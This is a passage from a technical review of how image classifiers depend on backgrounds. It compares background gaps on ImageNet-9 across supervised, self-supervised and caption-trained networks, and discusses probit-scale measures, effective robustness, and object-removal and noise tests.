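With Mixed-Same as the control, LeVLJEPA no longer has an advantage over SigLIP. Its gap is 11.3 points and SigLIP's is 11.1. LeVLJEPA's smaller total drop comes entirely from the step between Original and Mixed-Same, where it loses 6.0 points and SigLIP loses 7.0. It may be better at recognising rough cut-outs, or it may depend less on finer details of the setting, but we can't tell which from the scores. LeVLJEPA's gap is 0.8 points smaller than InfoNCE's, though sampling error could account for that difference.

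The three encoders share their architecture, pretraining images and test procedure, so neither network size nor the choice of images can explain the differences in their results. The remaining possible causes are the training objective, the settings that go with it (such as the learning rate) and chance variation between training runs. Together they change the gap by only about one point.

All three encoders use the same pool of images and all use captions, so the experiment doesn't test whether more images would help or whether captions are better than class labels. It also provides little evidence about the effect of accuracy, because the encoders all score between 65.4% and 66.3% with a linear head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

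### Nine classes or a thousand

The gaps of these caption-trained encoders are about twice as large as DINOv2's. The heads differ as well as the encoders, so learning from captions may not explain all of the additional reliance on backgrounds.

A nine-class head has to separate birds from categories such as dogs, vehicles and insects. Water helps with this because dogs and cars rarely appear on it. A 1,000-class head also has to separate one waterbird from another, and water helps much less with that because it appears behind both. Training on the finer task should put more weight on the shape of the bird's bill and the colour of its head, which stay the same when the bird is pasted onto a street. One would therefore expect a nine-class head to produce the larger gap.

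Xiao and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their ResNet-50's gap was more than twice as large after training on the nine classes as after training on all of ImageNet. But they trained the whole network each time, and the nine-class version had fewer images to learn from. The number of images may matter for heads too, since ImageNet-9's balanced training set has about 45,000 images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million.

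Scoring also differs, so the same network can get two different gaps from the same images. Xiao and colleagues' scoring can count an answer outside the nine groups as an error, while You's scoring adds up the probabilities within each group. Suppose a 1,000-class model is given a photo of a duck on a street and assigns 20% to "park bench", 15% to one kind of duck, 12% to a goose and less to everything else. If only the top class counts, the answer is "park bench", which is outside the nine groups, so it is wrong. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives "bird" at least 27%, so it wins.

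The study uses this summing to combine results from 24 published ImageNet classifiers and 48 models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-9. All 72 models then have nine scores per image, so their outputs are comparable in form, but the two groups still differ in what they learned to tell apart.

Scores vary between papers even for the same network design and test set. ResNet-50s trained with ImageNet labels score 76.3% on Mixed-Rand in Xiao and colleagues' study and 84.6% in Aniraj and colleagues' comparison, which used a more modern training recipe. Gaps collected from several papers would therefore reflect differences in recipe, head and scoring as well as any effect of pretraining. Measuring the effect of the head would require fitting both kinds of head to one fixed encoder and scoring them in the same way. This would take little compute, but it seems to be missing from the literature.

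### Earlier self-supervised networks

The type of head can't fully explain a large gap, because some older self-supervised networks have gaps of about 11 points with a 1,000-class head. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tested MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV, three prominent methods at the time, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture. They trained a linear head on ImageNet and reused it on ImageNet-9 without further training.

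Each method makes two altered crops of one photograph and trains the network to give them similar representations. The crops usually share a background, so the network can match two crops of a duck photograph using the pond instead of the duck.

Ryali and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by changing the backgrounds in a fraction of the pretraining images. The simplest version replaced the background with plain grey, and another used the background of a different image. MoCo-v2 trains a network to find the matching crop among 65,536 crops of other images, so for this method they also added a decoy with the same background as the original crop but a different picture in place of the object. A network that matches crops by background will pick the decoy and be penalised for it.

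The table shows the gaps with and without altered backgrounds. It uses the decoy version for MoCo-v2 and random backgrounds for the other two. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Method | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary training | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, altered backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 220 | 67.7% | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| MoCo-v2 | 800 | 71.0% | 10.0 | 4.4 |
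| BYOL | 300 | 72.7% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| BYOL | 1,000 | 73.8% | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| SwAV | 100 | 72.2% | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| SwAV | 800 | 74.9% | 11.4 | 9.0 |

A supervised ResNet-50 in the same study reaches 76.4% on ImageNet and has a gap of 7.3 points. BYOL's shorter run reaches 72.7% with a slightly smaller gap, while SwAV's longer run reaches 74.9% with a much larger one. Self-supervision alone therefore doesn't determine the gap. SwAV also trains the network to match small crops to large ones, and a small crop of a duck photograph may contain only water. Rewarding a match between that crop and the whole photograph could teach the association that ImageNet-9 tests, though the study didn't check this.

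Longer training raised ImageNet accuracy for all three methods, but the gap fell only for MoCo-v2. It rose by 2.5 points for BYOL and barely changed for SwAV. Ryali and colleagues suspect that MoCo-v2 differs because some of its 65,536 comparison crops have backgrounds like the original's, which discourages matching by background even without decoys. The ordinary runs weren't repeated, so the smaller changes may be noise. Still, BYOL and SwAV became more accurate on the same network without becoming less dependent on the background.

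The decoys had a much larger effect, cutting MoCo-v2's gap from 11.1 to 3.8 points in the shorter run and raising its Mixed-Rand accuracy from 70.7% to 84.1%. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by less than two points, to 69.5%. The supervised ResNet-50 is about seven points more accurate on ImageNet but scores 78.9% on Mixed-Rand. Here, training with decoys narrowed the gap far more than the difference in ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

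The linear head in these tests was trained on ordinary photographs, with objects in their usual settings, so the smaller gap must come from a change in the encoder's outputs. For MoCo-v2, accuracy on images with the object removed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.3%. For SwAV, it rose slightly, from 15.8% to 17.6%, even though the gap shrank, so the altered backgrounds didn't make every encoder discard information about scenes.

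Altering backgrounds during supervised training raised ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 76.4% to at most 76.6%. Ryali and colleagues think the method helps accuracy mainly when training compares images with one another, because the model can then use a shared background as a shortcut.

### DINOv3 and SigLIP 2

These older networks are far less accurate than current encoders, for which ImageNet-9 scores are hard to find. *DINOv3* reports robustness tests on other image sets, including ObjectNet, a collection of photographs in which an object's background, rotation and viewpoint vary. On ObjectNet, DINOv3 scores 13 points higher than DINOv2 and also beats SigLIP 2, a newer caption-trained family.

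With a gain that large, DINOv3 would probably classify more objects correctly on Mixed-Rand than DINOv2 does. It is much less certain that its gap would be smaller. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint along with the background, so a network can improve on it by getting better at recognising objects from unusual angles, such as a chair seen from above. DINOv2's ViT-L also scores high on random backgrounds yet has a larger gap than a weaker network does.

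## Why a smaller gap need not mean less use of the background

The background gap measures how many correct answers a network loses when the background no longer matches the object. A new background can only change an answer if the top classes had similar scores, and this is rare in an accurate network. If the network already recognises almost every duck by its bill and feathers, it will lose few correct answers when the pond is removed, even if the pond affects its scores as much as it affects a less accurate network's.

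### A two-cue model

A simple model puts numbers on this. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two classes. The object supplies evidence F for the right class, a matching background adds evidence B, and random noise with a variance of 1 is added to the total. The classifier is correct when the result is above zero, so

accuracy with a matching background = Φ(F + B)

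accuracy with an uninformative background = Φ(F),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%, so each extra unit of evidence adds fewer correct answers than the last.

A weak network with F = 0.7 and B = 0.4 scores Φ(1.1) = 86.4% with matching backgrounds and Φ(0.7) = 75.8% without them, a gap of 10.6 points. A strong network with F = 1.5 and B = 0.6 scores 98.2% and 93.3%, a gap of 4.9 points. The strong network's gap is less than half as large, even though the background gives it 50% more evidence.

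In one sense, the strong network does rely on the background less, because the background supplies 29% of its total evidence (0.6 out of 2.1), compared with 36% for the weak network. The model measures evidence in units of noise, so a network that only became less noisy would also have a larger F and a larger B, without giving the background more weight relative to the object.

The model simplifies the real task: it has two classes instead of nine, gives every photograph the same F and B, and assumes that evidence from the object and the background can be added together. It also treats a random background as neutral, but most backgrounds in Mixed-Rand come from a wrong class and may make that class a more likely answer. A value of B estimated from real scores therefore combines the help from a right background with the harm from a wrong one.

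### Published gaps on the probit scale

The probit scale reverses Φ. It converts each accuracy back into the amount of evidence that would produce it, and in the two-cue model the difference between two converted accuracies is exactly B:

probit gap = Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Mixed-Same) − Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Mixed-Rand).

MobileNetV3's accuracy of 69.7% on Mixed-Same converts to a probit of 0.516 and its 56.1% on Mixed-Rand to 0.154, so its probit gap is 0.36. The last column of the table lists gaps calculated the same way from other published accuracies. The studies don't report these gaps.

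| Network | Study | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Xiao and colleagues | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 0.36 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Xiao and colleagues | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | Xiao and colleagues | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2 | Xiao and colleagues | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 0.29 |
| BiT-R50x1 | Pinto and colleagues | 83.2% | 76.2% | 7.0 | 0.25 |
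| BiT-R50x3 | Pinto and colleagues | 85.1% | 80.2% | 4.9 | 0.19 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Pinto and colleagues | 81.2% | 75.3% | 5.8 | 0.20 |
| Swin-L | Pinto and colleagues | 93.0% | 88.5% | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| ViT-L/16 | Pinto and colleagues | 94.1% | 90.1% | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Pinto and colleagues | 95.2% | 91.6% | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Pinto and colleagues | 95.2% | 92.3% | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-152, supervised | Aniraj and colleagues | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 | 0.27 |
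| ViT-B, DINOv2 | Aniraj and colleagues | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | Aniraj and colleagues | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | 0.40 |
| Two-stage model, from DINOv2 ViT-B | Aniraj and colleagues | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 | 0.17 |

Sampling error could shift each probit gap by roughly 0.03 to 0.05, with the larger errors at the highest accuracies.

ResNet-50 still has a smaller gap than MobileNetV3 after conversion to probits, at 0.21 compared with 0.36. But ResNet-50 is an outlier among the five published networks in that study. The two networks with higher ImageNet accuracy both have a probit gap of 0.29, and the conversion weakens the rank correlation between accuracy and gap from −0.7 to −0.5.

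ConvNeXt's advantage over BiT disappears on the probit scale. BiT-R50x1 loses 7.0 points and ConvNeXt-XL loses 2.9, yet their probit gaps are 0.25 and 0.24. The six BiT networks range from 0.16 to 0.25 and the three ConvNeXt networks from 0.24 to 0.28, so if anything BiT, the older family, looks slightly less dependent on backgrounds. Converting to probits therefore removes much of the trend across the 13 networks. Tripling the width of the 50-layer BiT network still lowers the gap from 0.25 to 0.19, but a difference that small could be sampling error.

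The conversion matters most for the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, because training data can't explain their falling gap. From the least to the most accurate network, the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points, a drop of 41%. The probit gaps were 0.61, 0.61, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.57, a drop of about 6% from first to last, which is within sampling error. Better object recognition could therefore explain most of the apparent decline in these networks' reliance on backgrounds.

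DINOv2 compares less well in probits than in percentage points. Its ViT-L had a gap only slightly larger than the supervised ResNet-152's in points, but its probit gap is 0.40, against 0.27 for the ResNet. The encoders in *LeVLJEPA* also change order. The new method's gap was 0.8 points smaller than InfoNCE's, but its probit gap is slightly larger, at 0.51 against 0.50. SigLIP's probit gap is 0.46.

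Methods that target the background still reduce the gap when it is measured in probits. The two-stage model has a probit gap of 0.17, compared with 0.35 for the plain DINOv2 ViT-B. The decoys that Ryali and colleagues added to MoCo-v2's shorter training run cut its probit gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

Compression also doesn't explain the correlation in Li's test, because average accuracy there is about 50%, where the normal curve is steepest and compresses differences least. The least accurate classifier in the comparison, MobileNetV3-Small, scores 33.1% on random assignments of backgrounds and 23.2% on the hardest one, a shift of 0.30 on the probit scale. A classifier that scored 80% on the random assignments would lose about 9 points from the same shift. EVA Giant, the most accurate classifier, lost 4.6 points. Compression could explain a loss that small only if EVA Giant scored around 94% on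 the random assignments, far above the average.

### What each explanation predicts

A smaller gap could mean that a network uses the background less, that it has switched to another cue, or that it uses both object and background more strongly. The two-cue model gives different predictions for each. In the table below, background-only accuracy is Φ(B) because a removed object contributes no evidence. The switch row assumes that the new cue is on the object and exactly replaces the evidence lost from the background. The last row adds a simpler possibility, that only the object evidence grows.

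| | F | B | Background-only | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap in points | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.7 | 0.4 | 65.5% | 86.4% | 75.8% | 10.6 | 0.40 |
| Less use of the background | 0.7 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.8 | 0.20 |
| Switch to another cue | 0.9 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 86.4% | 81.6% | 4.8 | 0.20 |
| Stronger use of both | 1.5 | 0.6 | 72.6% | 98.2% | 93.3% | 4.9 | 0.60 |
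| Stronger use of the object only | 1.5 | 0.4 | 65.5% | 97.1% | 93.3% | 3.8 | 0.40 |

The gap in points falls to between 3.8 and 5.8 in every case, so it doesn't distinguish the explanations. Background-only accuracy and the probit gap separate some of them, because both measures rise when the network uses both cues more and fall when it uses the background less, whether or not another cue takes over. Mixed-Same accuracy can show whether another cue replaces the lost background evidence, because it holds steady if one does and falls if none does. Mixed-Rand accuracy is less informative because it rises whenever the object evidence grows, and in practice it would probably also rise when a network uses backgrounds less, since wrong backgrounds would cause fewer errors.

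Ryali and colleagues expected less use of backgrounds to lower accuracy on background-only images and raise it on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The two-cue model also predicts lower accuracy on background-only images, but it predicts lower accuracy on Mixed-Same too if B shrinks and nothing replaces it. Accuracy on Mixed-Same can rise only if the network also gets more evidence from the object, as MoCo-v2 did with decoys. Its accuracy on Mixed-Same rose from 81.8% to 87.9% while its background-only accuracy fell.

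This result fits the switch row best, but the new evidence needn't be the object's shape. A cut-out duck keeps its colours, feather texture and size, all of which count as part of the object in ImageNet-9. A network could also switch to a cue that cutting and pasting destroys, such as the way light from the scene falls on the bird. It would then score lower on both Mixed versions, and the gap between them could still be small.

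In Xiao and colleagues' nine-class networks, by contrast, Mixed-Rand accuracy rises from 54.2% to 78.0%, while background-only accuracy rises slightly and the probit gap hardly changes. This is close to the last row, with better use of the object and roughly unchanged use of the background. The small rise in background-only accuracy could also mean that the networks use both slightly more.

These rows describe averages, and responses of equal size on individual images can also mean different things. You's method, DECAF, gradually reveals a photograph and its background-swapped twin and tracks how a model's scores for the two differ. It separates that difference into three components: one that points the same way as the difference for the complete images, one that points the opposite way, and one that appears partway through and then vanishes. In cases from 72 models where the responses were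 almost equally large but the models behaved differently, the largest component matched the observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the size of the response alone.

### Effective robustness

The problem of comparing models of unequal accuracy also arises outside the study of backgrounds. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that falls from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a changed one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed test but loses 14 points instead of 5. Accuracy on the standard test is a confounder because it affects a model's expected accuracy on the changed one.

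Their solution is effective robustness. They fit a baseline β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the changed test from accuracy on the standard one, and then measure how far a given model lies above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − β(accuracy on the standard test).

Across 204 ImageNet models, most gains on changed photographs were no larger than this baseline predicted. The main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied data, though more data didn't always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the baseline, while a ResNet-101 trained on JFT's 300 million images scored 0.2 points below it.

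A rough estimate of effective robustness on ImageNet-9 treats Mixed-Same as the standard test and holds fixed a reference network's probit gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. If BiT-R50x1 kept its probit gap but reached ConvNeXt-XL's 95.2% on Mixed-Same, it would score 92.2% on Mixed-Rand. ConvNeXt-XL scores 92.3%, so its effective robustness relative to BiT is close to zero. With the supervised ResNet-152 as the reference, DINOv2's ViT-L should score about 92.4% on Mixed-Rand, but it scores 90.2%.

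The comparison with DINOv2 is also weakened because the two networks learned from different images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Each group scored relatively low on the other's standard test, which made its accuracy under distribution shift look better than expected.

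Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy from both standard tests at once, which shrinks the apparent advantage of CLIP models. Comparing Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand should reduce this problem because both use the same cut-outs, but one baseline may still not suit both kinds of training.

Even the direction of a trend in robustness can depend on how robustness is defined. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divided accuracy on changed images by accuracy on ordinary ones for a set of small transformers. This ratio rose with training length, with a correlation of 0.98 across 15 runs. When Ponnock instead measured robustness as the distance from a fitted baseline, it fell with longer training.

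### Why raw points still matter

Someone who uses a classifier cares how many of its answers are wrong. When random backgrounds replace matching ones, BiT-R50x1 gets about 284 fewer correct answers out of 4,050, and ConvNeXt-XL gets about 119 fewer. Although these losses correspond to the same amount of evidence, the user of BiT sees a larger increase in errors, and BiT starts with a lower score.

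*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) treats a smaller drop in accuracy as better robustness. The researchers collected a new test set by the same procedure as ImageNet's and found that accuracy on it was about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model at 70% would fall to 57.5% and a model at 80% to 68.6%, drops of 12.5 and 11.4 points. On the probit scale, these drops are 0.34 and 0.36. The more accurate model loses fewer correct answers, but there is no sign that the change of test set affects its evidence any less.

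Taori and colleagues want evidence of both effective robustness and relative robustness, so they report both. Relative robustness is the accuracy that a model gains or loses on the changed test after an intervention. They added it because a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests, and the resulting model would not be worth using.

Measures other than points are hard to justify for predicting accuracy losses on photographs like those in ImageNet-9. The probit gap becomes useful when objects are harder to see. Suppose fog reduces the strong network's object evidence in the two-cue model from 1.5 to 0.7 and leaves the background clear. The network now scores 90.3% with matching backgrounds and 75.8% without them, a gap of 14.5 points. This is larger than the weak network's gap on clear photographs. The strong network's background evidence has not changed,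 but its strong object evidence hid the effect of the background on clear photographs.

### Limits of the probit scale

The main argument for the probit scale is that it fits well. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on its newer replica for 219 models. On the probit scale, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation. But they also found that some changes of test set produce no such line. Among models that detect tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on tissue from a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. A good fit on other tests therefore doesn't show that a straight line would fit results on ImageNet-9.

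In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, fits slightly better than the probit scale. ConvNeXt-XL's gap is nearly equal to BiT-R50x1's on the probit scale but larger on the logit scale (0.51 against 0.44). Neither scale supports the claim that ConvNeXt-XL uses backgrounds less, and on the logit scale it appears to use them more.

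The good fit also doesn't confirm the explanation based on normally distributed noise. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derive approximately straight lines without assuming such noise. They assume only that more accurate models correctly classify nearly everything that weaker models do, and that the two test sets aren't too different. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images.

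Images also differ in difficulty. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a model in which each network has a skill s and image difficulty follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If random backgrounds make all images harder by the same amount, the probit gap is the same for networks of any skill. But random backgrounds probably also make difficulty more variable, since a misleading background does more harm than a neutral one. If this raised σ from 1 to 1.2, the probit gap would be about 0.07 wider at ConvNeXt-XL's accuracy than at BiT-R50x1's, even if both networks used backgrounds in the same way. Their nearly equal probit gaps could therefore hide a real improvement of that size.

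In a simple case, the number of classes matters little when comparing probit gaps. With nine classes, the right class has to score above the highest of the eight wrong ones. If the eight scores have independent noise of equal size, their maximum is roughly normal too, and all the probit gaps grow by about the same factor, 1.2. But a real background can favor a particular class, as a pond favors fish, and networks with 1,000 classes can also give answers outside the nine groups, so probit gaps from different kinds of classifier aren't safely comparable.

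Errors in the test labels affect the strongest networks most, because near 100% a small error in measured accuracy produces a large error in the evidence estimated from it. If 2% of the labels are wrong and no network gets credit for those images, correcting for this raises ConvNeXt-XL's probit gap from 0.24 to 0.34 but BiT-R50x1's only from 0.25 to 0.27.

Errors in the training labels can even reverse the relation between accuracy on the original kind of data and accuracy on changed data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with colours that partly predicted the label. When few labels were wrong, networks that were more accurate on the original kind of data were also more accurate after colour became less predictive, but when many were wrong, the more accurate networks did worse after the change. The same reversal occurred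 with satellite photographs, and stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels prevented it. A baseline fitted to such networks would slope downwards. ImageNet-9 shows no sign of this, since accuracy on Mixed-Rand generally rises with accuracy on ImageNet.

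## Tests that remove or corrupt the object or the background

The two-cue model predicts that if the background gap shrinks because a network uses the background less, the network's accuracy on images without the object will also fall.

### Naming the object from the background alone

Background-only accuracy rose from 15.7% to 20.6% across Xiao and colleagues' five published networks, a difference of about 200 images out of 4,050. Sampling error can't explain that difference, but accuracy dipped to 11.9% in between, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend.

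The backgrounds contain much more information than these scores suggest. Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 only on tiled backgrounds, and it classified 50.3% of new ones correctly. Another ResNet-50, trained on the same number of ordinary photographs, classified 40.5% correctly, although it had never been trained on backgrounds without objects. Its margin over chance was about three quarters of that achieved by the network trained on backgrounds.

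In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on 32 published networks with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used a white patch to cover the labelled object in each of 31,801 validation images. The table gives results for seven of the networks. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits each layer into parallel groups.

| Network | Intact images | Object covered |
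|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50, extra data | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101, extra data | 87.4% | 5.88% |

Guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. ResNet-18 classifies about 280 of the covered images correctly, and the larger ResNeXt, pretrained on about a billion images, classifies about 1,870 correctly. That is more than six times as many, though ResNeXt's accuracy on intact images is less than a fifth higher than ResNet-18's.

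Sehwag and colleagues also put the objects on white or textured backgrounds. All the networks lost accuracy, but the more accurate ones lost less. The two-cue model predicts both this smaller loss and better recognition from the background alone when a network uses both cues more strongly.

The drop in accuracy also depends on what replaces the background. On VOC12, another photo dataset, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. Both replacements remove the original scene, so the further 29-point drop must come from interference by the texture.

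### Images that need the background

In Xiao and colleagues' image-by-image count, a network trained on the nine classes classified about 35% of the test images correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly with random ones. The original background seemed to mislead the network in only 3% of images, where it misclassified both the photograph and the background alone but recognised the object against a different background. *ImageNet-Hard*, a 2023 study of how zooming affects classifiers, also has examples of images that a classifier needs the background to recognise, including a goose and a parachute that it gets wrong once the background is removed.

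The 35% comes from one kind of network, so it doesn't show whether the share falls as accuracy rises, but the published scores put limits on the share. MobileNetV3 classifies 91.0% of the original images correctly and 56.1% of the Mixed-Rand images, so at least 34.9% of images must change from right to wrong. The most accurate of the five networks scores 96.8% and 77.6%, so its share can't exceed 22.4%, its total error rate on Mixed-Rand.

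More accurate networks therefore need the matching background for fewer images, or at least are less affected by cutting and pasting, but better object recognition alone could explain this.

### Leftover objects and outlines

Background-only accuracy may instead rise because better networks are more likely to recognise objects that annotators missed. If an annotator boxed one duck and overlooked another behind it, covering the first leaves the second in view, and the test counts recognising it as use of the background.

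Leftover objects can't account for much of the rise in Xiao and colleagues' test, because the researchers had removed such images by hand.

Sehwag and colleagues did no such check, though they acknowledged the problem, giving the example of a photograph in which only some of the ants have bounding boxes. They dropped images whose object covers less than 5% or more than 70% of the picture, then judged each network relative to ResNet-18, assuming that labelling errors affect all networks. The errors may well do so, but not equally, because a partly hidden ant helps only a network that can recognise it.

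Leftover objects that are easy to see can't explain the sixfold rise. If all of ResNet-18's correct answers came from leftover objects as recognisable as ordinary ones, about 1.2% of the images would contain such an object, and the larger ResNeXt would get about 1.0% right, not 5.88%. To explain the rise, most of the leftovers would have to be so small or well hidden that ResNet-18 missed nearly all of them. Some surely are, so the sixfold figure is probably too high, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the rise.

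The patch can also reveal the class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on cut-out objects against black, so it never saw a real background. It still scored 22.6% on the tiled backgrounds, twice chance, presumably because it could detect the size of the patch. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored only 14.6%, so the patch is harder to use as a clue after training on full scenes.

Blacking out only the object causes a bigger problem, because its outline stays visible. When Xiao and colleagues gave a network about four times as many training images, its accuracy rose only from 32.9% to 34.0% on backgrounds with a black rectangle over the object, but from 42.2% to 55.8% on those with a black silhouette in its place. The larger training set had mainly improved the network's use of outlines. A test that leaves the outline in the picture will therefore make better networks appear to rely more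 on the background when they are recognising the object's shape.

*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) found that the shape of the hole left by a removed animal leaks the same kind of information to models that identify individual jaguars. It divided each model's performance on the background alone by its performance on the animal alone. For most models, this ratio fell when an image generator filled the jaguar-shaped hole with plants. The researchers instructed the generator to include no animals so that it wouldn't paint the jaguar back in.

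Xiao and colleagues' hand-checked test covers objects with rectangular patches, which hide their outlines. Scores on this test rise slightly with ImageNet accuracy. They should fall if more accurate models use the background less or switch to another cue, so the rise is evidence against both explanations of the general trend. It doesn't clearly show whether these models use both the object and the background more, or only the object, because a rise of a few points could come partly from the patches. Sehwag and colleagues found a much larger rise, which favours stronger use of both, even after a generous allowance for leftover object cues.

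Neither test shows how much the pond counts when the duck is visible, however.

### Painted-out objects on their own and other backgrounds

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the effect of the background with the object in view. They removed the object from each ImageNet photograph and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They then shrank the object's box and pasted it onto either its own filled-in background or that of a random image. The table shows results for centred objects that cover a quarter of the picture.

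| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Own background | Random background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 |
| Hiera-B | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 26.8 |
| MViTv2-S | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 22.5 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 27.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 16.6 |

ConvNeXt-B, the most accurate of the five networks on ImageNet and the only one with extra pretraining data, loses the least accuracy. ResNet-50, the least accurate on ImageNet, has the second-smallest loss. The other three networks, which all use self-attention, are more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but each scores at least seven points lower than ResNet-50 on random backgrounds.

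The training recipe can increase the loss even when the architecture stays the same. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation with one whose recipe included strong augmentation, such as blending images and erasing parts of them. The first reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet and the second 80.3%. The second was also more accurate with the object's own background (72.9% against 65.9%) but slightly less accurate with a random one (45.1% against 46.6%). It therefore lost 27.8 points when the background was replaced, while the first lost 19.3. On the probit scale, the losses were 0.73 and 0.49. In this comparison, the more accurate network does seem to rely more on the background.

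Higher accuracy does not generally have this effect, though. The ResNet-50 in the table loses only 16.6 points, even though its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same as that of the one with strong augmentation.

Leftover objects could also distort these results, since a second, unboxed duck would help the model when the object is on its own background. Fatima and colleagues compared ImageNet's boxes with those from an automatic object detector, found an average overlap of 87%, and concluded that leftovers were negligible. The overlap is reassuring for most classes, but it was below 80% in 139 classes, and a high average doesn't rule out missed objects in individual images.

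A harder version used ten animal classes, mostly dog breeds, on backgrounds that ConvNeXt-B could classify without the object, such as those of snorkels and volleyballs. With objects the same size as before, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 45.4% and ResNet-50's from 79.4% to 35.6%. The other three networks ended between 16.0% and 18.4%. These figures are rough because each condition had only 500 images, but the difference between ResNet-50 and the three more accurate networks is far too large to be due to chance.

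### Noise on the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a dataset called RIVAL10 to test models' sensitivity to the object and the background without removing either. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They added random noise at seven strengths to the object's pixels in one copy of each test image and to the background in another.

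If noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background, the network depends more on the object. But networks differ in how well they tolerate noise of any kind, and a network that gets nearly everything right, or nearly everything wrong, has little room to show a difference. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) therefore divides the difference by the largest one possible:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)),

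where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and m is the average of the two. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that noise on the background does more harm.

Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. Its average is 70%, and the largest possible difference at that average is 60 points (100% and 40%), so its RFS is 20/60 = 0.33. Suppose a second network scores 95% and 85%. Its scores differ by only 10 points, but the largest possible difference at its average of 90% is 20 points, so its RFS is 10/20 = 0.50.

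This correction can go too far. Suppose, in the two-cue model, that noise on the object removes 1 unit of evidence and noise on the background removes 0.5. A network that starts with 2 units then scores 84.1% with object noise and 93.3% with background noise, which gives an RFS of 0.41. A network that starts with 3 units scores 97.7% and 99.4%, which gives an RFS of 0.57. The noise removes the same evidence from both networks, but the stronger one appears to depend more on the object. A higher RFS in a more accurate network is therefore weak evidence that it relies less on backgrounds.

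Moayeri and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a linear head for the ten classes. All the networks scored above 90% on intact images. Larger ones kept more of their accuracy under noise, and size helped transformers more than ResNets. The ResNets ranged from 11 to 59 million parameters and the ordinary vision transformers from 5 to 86 million. But the larger networks tolerated noise better wherever it fell, so this result doesn't show that they depend more on the object.

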